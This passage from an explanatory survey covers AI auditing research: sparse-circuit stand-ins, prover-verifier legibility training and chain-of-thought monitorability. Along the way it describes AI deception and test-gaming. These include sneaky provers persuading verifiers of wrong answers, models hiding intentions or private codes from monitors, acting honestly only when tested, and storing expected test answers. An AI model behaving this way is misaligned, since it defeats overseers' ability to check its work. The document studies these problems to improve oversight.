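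A simplified stand-in can mislead a safety audit by generalising either worse or better than the deployed model. If it generalises worse, an auditor may conclude that the deployed model can't write malware in an obscure programming language when it can. If it generalises better, as one-hot attention did on deeper strings, the auditor may expect a safeguard to hold in very long conversations when it fails in the deployed model. Auditors therefore can't assume that simplification errs on the side of caution, or correct for it by adding a margin in one direction.

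### Training a model with very few connections

Friedman and colleagues simplified existing models. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models that were simple from the start, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a transformer's weights to zero, whereas the sparse attention described earlier only removes links between tokens.

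After every training step, the training procedure keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. All weights can be nonzero at first, and the number allowed falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The training data was Python code written by other language models, much of it deliberately simple.

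Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and searched for the circuit that handles each one. The search puts a switch on every node, meaning each neuron, each attention channel and each place where a layer reads from or writes to the activation. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The search then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\tau)+\lambda\sum_i H(\tau_i)$$

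where $\tau_i$ is a trainable number for node $i$, and $H(\tau_i)$ is 1 if the node is on and 0 if it is off. The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises the size of the circuit. Because $H$ jumps between 0 and 1, it gives training no slope to follow, so the procedure substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. At the end, it looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

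Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights in use) with a similar loss on ordinary code. The small circuits could do the tasks alone, and removing them from the full model severely damaged its performance.

The clearest circuit closes strings. Python lets a programmer open a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark has to match. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

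1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. The head uses the other neuron as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching close.

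Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. The string circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit's task uses only 9. Other circuits were much more tangled. The six channels in a circuit for nested lists, for example, have 283 connections.

This readability requires 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, both to train a sparse model and to run it. Part of the reason is that weights scattered at random don't form the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. On an Nvidia H100, the units built for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method can't produce a frontier model or fully explain one, and suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3. The extra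 computation is one reason that Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, looked for a less compute-intensive way to find circuits in dense models.

### Whether a pruned circuit describes the sparse model

A pruned circuit stands in for the sparse model it came from, which in turn stands in for the dense model. An auditor who uses the circuit to explain the dense model therefore relies on both substitutions, and there is evidence that pruning can go wrong.

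Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. Drori then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task, where the target was "when" if a sentence about a girl should continue with "she", and "is" if a sentence about a boy should continue with "he". Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It is some reassurance that this circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. But the model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning method had built a mechanism from parts that do other things.

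In another experiment, the model had to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching it to the first name or by choosing the one that doesn't match the second. When both people have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong answer. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule alone. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

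This is the same failure that Friedman and colleagues found, in which the stand-in appears to match the model perfectly on familiar inputs but follows the wrong rule. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits and, Drori suspects, less faithful ones. The results therefore count less against the OpenAI circuits, which Gao and colleagues found using averages and checked by hand. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, which requires that an auditor can replace any supposedly irrelevant node's value with one from a random text without harming the circuit.

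### Reading one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task the researcher has already thought of. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead started from individual weights in the feed-forward layers and asked when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those tokens, such as "a letter after a quotation mark".

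The researchers test a description by removing the weight everywhere except where the program predicts it matters. Suppose that removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.010 nats. If restoring it only at the predicted places leaves a rise of 0.002, the description recovers 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only at all the other places leaves a rise of 0.009, those places account for 10%. A description passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, it applies to no more than half of the text, and the other places account for at most 25%. They then repeat the test on ten new pieces of text.

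| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. Sparse training helps, and its advantage is larger under the stricter test. In Pythia-70m, nearly all of the apparent successes disappeared on new text, so a description checked only against the text it was written from is almost useless for that model. Even in the best model, 85% of the weights have no reliable short description. A description that passes the test covers only when a weight matters, and an auditor would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

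### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model trained by itself does the same tasks as the dense model but is otherwise independent of it. To make the sparse model a stand-in for a particular dense model, Gao and colleagues train it together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's activation $h_i^d$ into a sparse one, and a decoder $g_i$, which turns the sparse model's activation $h_i^s$ into a dense one. The dense model stays fixed during training and serves as the target.

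The sparse model keeps its ordinary language-modelling loss, and three further losses tie it to the dense model. The first makes the translations accurate:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}=\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big)\Big]$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. The other two losses test whether either model can take over from the other partway through:

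$$\mathcal L_{d\to s}=\sum_i D_{KL}\Big(y^d\,\Big\|\,M^s_{\ge i}\big(f_i(h_i^d)\big)\Big),\qquad \mathcal L_{s\to d}=\sum_i D_{KL}\Big(y^d\,\Big\|\,M^d_{\ge i}\big(g_i(h_i^s)\big)\Big)$$

Here $y^d$ is the dense model's normal output distribution, and $M^s_{\ge i}$ and $M^d_{\ge i}$ are the layers of the sparse and dense models from point $i$ onwards. In $\mathcal L_{d\to s}$, the dense model begins the computation and the sparse model finishes it. In $\mathcal L_{s\to d}$, the sparse model goes first. Both hybrids should make the same predictions as the dense model alone.

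These losses are much stricter than matching outputs, since the two models have to match at every layer. But a four-layer transformer has eight attention and feed-forward layers, so there are 256 ways to choose the sparse or dense version of each, and the losses cover only the combinations that switch between versions once. Like the retraining objectives discussed earlier, they also do little to capture mechanisms the model rarely uses.

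Gao and colleagues tried the bridges in two steering tests, using a four-layer dense model and two four-layer sparse models. In each test, they found a readable channel in the sparse model, worked out how its value would differ on a contrasting prompt, and translated that difference into a change to the dense model's activations:

$$\Delta h^d_t=\alpha\,(a'_t-a_t)\,r$$

At token $t$, the channel's value is $a_t$ on the actual prompt and $a'_t$ on the contrasting one. The list $r$ is this channel's part of the bridge, rescaled for the dense model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength from 0 to 1.

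The first test used a channel for the type of quotation mark. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the researchers steered the channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The second test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with words such as "if" or "while", which have to end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Steering the channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker than in the first test. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

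### What steering shows about the dense model

The steering tests show that the dense model's later layers respond to the translated change. The dense model may not normally use the same signal, though, because an intervention can work by creating a signal that the model never produces itself.

Suppose, for example, that changing the prompt from double to single quotation marks changes an activation by $\Delta=(1,0)$, but the output depends only on the second number. Copying the whole activation from one run into the other then has no effect on the output. But copying only the part of the change that lies along the diagonal $d=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ adds $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to the activation, which moves the output by ½. A researcher who looked only at this second result would think that the diagonal carries information about the type of quotation mark to the output, although nothing at this location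 does.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that this happens often when researchers train the direction. They studied distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of an activation to copy in order to change a model's answer. For comparison, they copied the whole activation, which involves no training and so transfers only what the network computed. In one example, a small model judged a film review. Copying the whole activation at one verb moved the answer 9% as far as changing the review itself did, while copying only the learned part moved it 86% as far.

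Across six small models, the learned part had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In a separate count, the learned part changed the answer at 4,300 locations where the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when Tanyel and Ayvaz copied it together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small; the median was 4% of the effect of changing the input. When they trained the method to match the whole activation's effect instead of favouring the new answer, the learned effects came close to it, so most of the excess had come from the training objective.

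Tanyel and Ayvaz's result, which didn't come from testing bridges, doesn't carry over directly, because Gao and colleagues never trained a bridge to make steering as strong as possible. The matching loss also pulls the translated activations towards ones that the dense model produces. But $\mathcal L_{s\to d}$ rewards any translation that leads the dense layers to the right output, so a bridge could work partly by activating something that the dense model doesn't normally use. Matching the model's behaviour doesn't rule this out. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a different kind of stand-in, made of small networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers. In a toy model with a known circuit, these networks could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still reproduce the behaviour.

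An auditor could check a bridge by copying the dense model's whole activation at the opening quotation mark from a single-quoted prompt into a double-quoted one. If this has little effect but the translated change has a large one, the bridge relies on something that the dense model doesn't use at that location. If the two effects are similar in size, the translated change may still point in a different direction from the model's own signal. The auditor should then remove the translated change's direction from the dense model's activations and see whether the model can still close strings correctly.

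### A failure that carried over

The best evidence that we can learn about dense models from sparse circuits came from a mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted. One of their circuits determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head treats a high average as a sign of nesting.

The average number of open brackets per token shrinks as other tokens are added. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more open brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this on the full sparse model, and it did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

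This is stronger evidence than a match on ordinary code, because the researchers derived an unexpected failure from the mechanism and then found it in models they had not used to derive it. The work on bracket strings adds some independent support. The dense transformers that Friedman and colleagues trained also appeared to estimate depth by attending broadly over the whole string, and a known hand-written solution estimates depth by averaging.

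But many other mechanisms would also get worse on long lists. For example, a dense model might attend directly to the right bracket, but do so less reliably as the number of other tokens grows. A more specific prediction would help distinguish averaging from these alternatives. The sparse circuit can also fail when a comment before a flat list contains unmatched open brackets, because they raise the average. If dense models failed on the same comments, and padding the text with irrelevant tokens cancelled the effect, averaging would be a much better explanation than a general weakness with long inputs. Even then, the finding would cover only one simple skill in small models trained on code.

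### What a stand-in has to pass

A stand-in can support a safety claim about the deployed model only if the two models agree on unfamiliar inputs. These inputs should differ from the data used to create the stand-in in several ways, such as language, length and subject. In experiments by Friedman and colleagues, agreement under one kind of change did not guarantee agreement under others. The auditor should compare the models prompt by prompt, because differences can cancel out in an overall score.

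To support a claim about why the deployed model behaves as it does, the stand-in and the deployed model must also respond alike to interventions. If refusals in the stand-in depend on a feature for danger, then removing the matching signal from the deployed model should stop its refusals, and copying that signal from a dangerous prompt into a harmless one should cause them. The auditor should compare both effects with the effect of copying the whole activation. The auditor should also repeat the analysis on a control where no real mechanism exists, such as Drori's nonsense task, because a flexible enough search may find a neat circuit even there.

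Finally, the stand-in has to agree with the deployed model on the rare behaviour that the claim is about. Rare behaviour barely affects average agreement, so the auditor has to draw the questions in $L_\mu$ from prompts that could elicit it, and report the error on those separately. Gao and colleagues propose a similar focus in training, with a bridged sparse model built only for a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. That would save compute and give rare behaviour more weight, but the stand-in would be trained even less on everything else.

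An auditor who finds a suspicious behaviour in a stand-in can run the same prompt on the deployed model to check whether it behaves the same way. But if the stand-in lacks a behaviour that the deployed model has, studying the stand-in won't give the auditor a prompt to test. To estimate how often stand-ins miss behaviours, the auditor could plant known ones in copies of the original model, as suggested earlier for finetuned models, then build stand-ins from those copies and count how many of the planted behaviours remain. The count would apply only to hidden behaviours that resemble the planted ones, and a deceptive tendency that arose during ordinary training might not resemble them.

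## Training solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Some safety questions can be answered without knowing how a model works, and so without a stand-in. If the model writes out a solution along with its answer, a person or a weaker model can check the solution. Researchers have trained models to write solutions that are easier to check, but in the first large experiment this sacrificed a lot of accuracy. A later method avoids most of that loss by leaving the model unchanged and training a second one to rewrite its solutions. A rewritten solution can show that an answer is right, but it is poor evidence of how the first model reached that answer.

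### Correct solutions that people can't follow

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems because a program can grade the answers. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by reinforcement learning, giving it a numerical reward only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible.

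OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured legibility by giving people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

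### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues then added a checker to the training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores them. The prover's prompt assigns it one of two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for right answers that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong answers that do. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. It sees equal numbers of each, from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
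2. They train a fresh prover in both roles, typically until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again.

A trick that fools one verifier therefore becomes a training example for the next.

The aim is a prover and verifier with two properties. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $v(x,z)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. Completeness means that the helpful prover $h$ solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution:

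$$c(x,h(x))=v(x,h(x))=1\quad\text{for every }x$$

Soundness means that no prover $s$ in the same family of models $\mathcal H$ can get a wrong answer accepted:

$$c(x,s(x))=0\ \Rightarrow\ v(x,s(x))=0\quad\text{for every }s\in\mathcal H\text{ and every }x$$

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Real models only approximate either property. Because $c$ depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step counts as correct, and training teaches the verifier to accept it.

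Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did about as well as on the starting model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, but the evidence for this drop is weak. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy.

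The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against them, and these needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when the two models had equal compute, the verifier stopped improving from round to round and the solutions became hard to read. The researchers acknowledge that poor training settings could explain both failures.

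### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of about 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, so the helpful prover got about twice as many problems wrong. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The name follows Leike (2022), who uses "performance tax" in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* to mean the performance a system loses because its developers aligned it.

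Part of the loss comes from the reward. For each problem and role, the procedure samples a batch of solutions and subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. In the helpful role, a solution that scores above the average earns the difference if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong.

| Helpful prover's solution | Verifier score | Score minus average | Reward |
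|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but clear | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right but hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong and hard to follow | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct but confusing solution receives a lower reward than a clear but wrong one. This reward discourages a model from trying several methods and backing out of dead ends, even when it can solve a hard problem only that way. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized persuasiveness over correctness. When they reversed the priority, the two provers quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to tell the styles apart instead of checking the mathematics.

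The conflict arises because the same text is both the working that helps the model reach an answer and the proof that a checker reads. Kirchner and colleagues therefore say their measurement may overstate the legibility tax, since a model could do its working separately and then write a proof. Part of the accuracy loss may also come from the sneaky role, because both roles share one set of weights and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

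Newer models show some sign of the same tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Among 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped the weak models less (a correlation of −0.39). But Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and wrote the most helpful reasoning, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow.

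### A translator for a frozen solver

Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from making the solution easier to check, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They train one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the working for the checker.

They also change the definition of completeness. The original one requires the prover to solve every problem, which mixes ability with clarity. Under theirs, the verifier only has to accept the solutions that are right:

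$$c(x,z)=1\ \Rightarrow\ v(x,z)=1$$

Here $z$ is the translator's output. If a system solves 60 of 100 problems and the verifier accepts those 60 solutions and rejects the other 40, the system meets the new definition but fails the old one.

As before, a sneaky opponent tries to get wrong answers accepted, and the verifier trains on both translators' outputs. Write $v'$ for the verifier's score after rescaling it within a batch, so that the average is zero. For problems that the solver got right, the rewards for above-average scores are

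$$R_{\text{translator}}=\begin{cases}v'&\text{same answer as the solver}\\-2&\text{different answer}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{sneaky}}=\begin{cases}v'&\text{wrong answer}\\-2&\text{right answer}\end{cases}$$

A score at or below the average earns −2 in either role. The translator can't gain by replacing a difficult answer with one that is easier to defend. The solver is no longer being trained, so its accuracy can't fall.

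Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They measured the following accuracies on 1,024 test problems in school mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Original game, their version | 22.3 |

The translator reduced accuracy by the equivalent of one problem in 1,024. The comparison with the original game is less informative than the 35-point gap suggests. Kim and Lee's version used different models, a different training algorithm and a different loss for the verifier. They stopped it after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They also suggest that accuracy may have dropped because the prover in the original game had no room to reason before writing its proof. A fairer comparison would let that prover reason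 first and show the verifier only the final text.

Kim and Lee ran no human test, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier for people to check. They report that the text generally became shorter and more structured, but one of their samples shows that shorter isn't always clearer. In that problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver computed 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator wrote down 42 and 126, then gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same steps and gave 126. A reader has to do the addition to tell which answer is right.

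Wrong answers from the solver are a harder problem, and this solver was wrong 43% of the time. The translator has to keep the wrong answer, so it then has the same task as the sneaky translator, as Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof. In practice, they reverse the sign of the reward in these cases, so an above-average score earns $-v'$. But a rescaled score in a batch of four can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most persuasive defence of a wrong answer is penalised less than an unpersuasive one, which gets a flat penalty of 2. Training therefore still favours translations that make wrong answers look better than average, and the verifier has to catch them.

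Kim and Lee prove that at the game's equilibrium the verifier accepts every correct translation and can't be fooled. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, but their verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, isn't perfect, and they don't report how often it accepts a wrong answer.

### A valid proof from an unsound solver

Freezing the solver keeps its weights the same, so whatever an earlier audit established about it still applies. But the deployed system now includes the translator too, so the developer needs to test the two together.

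The translation itself is much weaker evidence about the solver. Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, a much weaker requirement than matching what the solver computed. Their translator met this requirement on 99.8% of test problems, but they gave it the solver's final answer in the prompt and told it to end with that answer, so the high rate of agreement mostly shows that the translator can copy. They also asked it for "the exact same reasoning", but no part of the reward depends on it.

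Suppose a solver is asked what fraction of a hall's 64 seats are empty when 16 are. It crosses out the 6 in both numbers and gets ¼. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this cancellation as an example of a right answer reached by numerical coincidence. The translator keeps the ¼ and writes a proper proof, dividing 16 and 64 by 16. The proof is valid, so the verifier should accept it. If 26 seats are empty, the same shortcut turns 26/64 into 2/4, or one half, when the correct fraction is 13/32, about 41%. An auditor who had read only the first proof would have expected the solver to get this right.

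Real models make mistakes of this sort. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) quotes a model's solution to a problem about a reader who was on page 60 an hour ago, is on page 90 now and has 120 pages left. The model wrote 60 − 90 = −30, then divided 120 by 30 and correctly answered 4 hours. A translator asked to be clear would probably write 90 − 60 = 30, which would remove the only visible sign of the error.

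How often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning depends on the model and the problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that Kim and Lee's problems extend. Those figures come from an automated score and depend on its cut-off. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 problems that they had picked because a small model solved them only by unsound reasoning. GPT-5 gave unsound solutions for 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini did so for 12 of its 25. Rates on ordinary problems should be lower because these problems were selected for unsound reasoning.

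Models are more likely to reach right answers through invalid working when problems are unfamiliar. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on valid solutions to artificial problems, using a format in which a program can check every step. Invalid working accompanied 0.5% of right answers on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, and 31.6% on problems with 23. In just over half of those cases at 23 operations, the arithmetic and notation were fine, and the mistake showed only when the steps were compared with the problem. A translator that tidied up such working could make the solver look most reliable on the problems where it is least reliable.

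The conclusion "this answer is correct" can still hold despite all of this, because a valid proof establishes its answer wherever the proof came from. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a user accepts a claim because it passes checks, without knowing how the model produced it. They want each check to have a known chance of catching a false claim, whatever the model writes. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, checking one requirement at random has a 1/20 chance of finding the conflict, and 45 such checks find it about 90% of the time. A trained verifier offers no such guarantee, because it has only withstood the attacks that someone tried.

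A valid proof from the translator doesn't show that the solver reasons soundly, that it will be right on a new kind of problem, or that it has no hidden reason for its answers. If a solver gave honest answers only when it recognised a test, the translator could still write the same valid proofs for those answers. The method also needs training problems with known answers, and an auditor rarely has those for questions such as whether a plan is safe.

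An auditor could test how closely a translator follows its solver by changing one step of the solver's working, but not the final answer, and checking whether the change appears in the translation. Rewarding the translator for including such changes would make its proofs follow the solver's reasoning more closely, but the proofs would then also include the solver's mistakes, and the verifier might reject right answers. A developer could instead train the solver to reason better. Mang and colleagues rewarded a model for sound steps as well as right answers and cut unexplained jumps to the right answer by 71%. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between improving a verifier that looks for faults in mathematical proofs and using it to train the model that writes the proofs. Training the solver in either way changes it, so earlier audits of it would no longer automatically apply.

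Freezing the solver preserves its original working, so an auditor interested in the solver's reasoning should start with that instead of the translation. According to Kirchner and colleagues, another reason to leave the working alone is that training it to look good to a checker could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

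## Training the chain of thought to reveal more

A solver's own working is better evidence of its reasoning than a translated proof, but it can still leave out what drove the answer. A model's chain of thought is the working it writes before it answers. Developers use it for oversight by having a monitor, usually another language model, check it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In 2026, several groups trained models to write reasoning that reveals more to a monitor. The training often succeeds, but partly by changing what the model does, so the trained model can be a poor guide to the original.

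### Why the reasoning can leave out the reason

Training usually rewards the final output, so it shapes the reasoning only as far as the reasoning helps produce a rewarded output. A model can also compute things in its activations without writing them down. Suppose a user's message reveals their politics, and the model tilts its policy advice to suit them. If it can do this without written steps, ordinary training doesn't encourage it to mention the tilt. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that limits in models' architecture force them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. This helps a monitor detect misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning, but a model may be able to flatter a user without planning.

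Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a chain of thought, faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computed, and monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a particular behaviour by reading it. A model that rejects a job applicant because of her name might write a clear paragraph about her lack of experience, which is legible but unfaithful. If the paragraph also keeps mentioning her name, a monitor may correctly flag the decision, even though the stated reason is still false.

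Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. In their first case study, models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three language models judged the analyses after seeing the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by one model, the jury gave the right verdict 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Li and colleagues also found a direction in the first model's activations that was linked to spotting a flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions.

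In the second study, the prompt falsely claimed that an expert had endorsed a wrong answer. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the mechanism inside the model failed.

Neither study fully separates faithfulness from monitorability. The evidence that the security reasoning was faithful is weak, and nobody established that the reasoning about experts was unfaithful. The studies do show that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information, and that it can get a perfect score without needing the reasoning. Li and colleagues want every oversight claim to list the links from model to reasoning, from reasoning to output, and from both of these to the monitor, and to label each link as supported, unsupported or assumed.

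### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, wanted to improve monitorability without deciding in advance what a monitor should look for. They reward reasoning for carrying information about the output, whatever the output is. For each prompt $x$, the procedure samples a group of $n$ reasoning texts $z_i$, each with its output $o_i$. It then asks how probable each output would have been after every reasoning text in the group:

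$$r_i^{\text{MI}}=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for an output, $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens, and MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the group has four reasoning texts and the output is the single word "No". If "No" has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If all four texts are so vague that "No" has a probability of 0.5 after each, the reward is zero.

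A good average could hide a few uninformative texts, and those may be the ones that matter. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so that improving an already informative text earns no extra reward. This concentrates training on the least informative texts.

The reward alone would permit a private code. A model could start to write "Let me think" whenever it was about to cheat and "Let me check" whenever it wasn't. Each phrase would predict the output perfectly, but a monitor wouldn't know what it meant. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training can change which output follows a given reasoning text:

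$$\max_\theta\ \mathrm{LCVaR}_{0.75}\big(r^{\text{MI}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left[\sum_o\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x,z)}-1\right]\le\epsilon$$

LCVaR is the average over the lowest rewards, here the bottom 75%. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version. The quantity in square brackets is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero if the two models respond to the reasoning text in the same way. An adjustable weight enforces the limit $\epsilon$, much like the multiplier used for sparse attention. The information reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning, and the divergence penalty only how it writes its output.

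The limits that Anwar and colleagues used, mostly between 0.4 and 1, are fairly loose. If a reasoning text originally led to two outputs equally often, a divergence of 0.4 would allow a split of about 82 to 18, and a divergence of 1 would allow the model to choose the same output every time. These limits therefore discourage a private code but don't rule it out.

The reward also doesn't work when the prompt already makes the output certain, because the reasoning then has no uncertainty to reduce. If a model always answers a question with the same lie, every reasoning text in the group leads to that lie, and an honest admission earns no reward. The model would have to learn to admit the lie from its training on other prompts.

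### Revelation and replacement

The constraint fixes, approximately, what the model does after each reasoning text. It doesn't fix how often the model writes each text, and the overall distribution of outputs depends on both:

$$\pi_\theta(o\mid x)=\sum_z \pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)$$

Consider a model that writes a program to pass some visible tests. It can solve the problem or game the tests, for instance by storing the expected answers. The table shows how often it writes each of three kinds of reasoning, before training and after two possible kinds of change.

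| Reasoning | Chance of gaming afterwards | Before | Revelation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguely describes a general method | 90% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Admits to handling only the visible tests | 90% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Works through a real solution | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Overall rate of gaming | | 82% | 82% | 10% |

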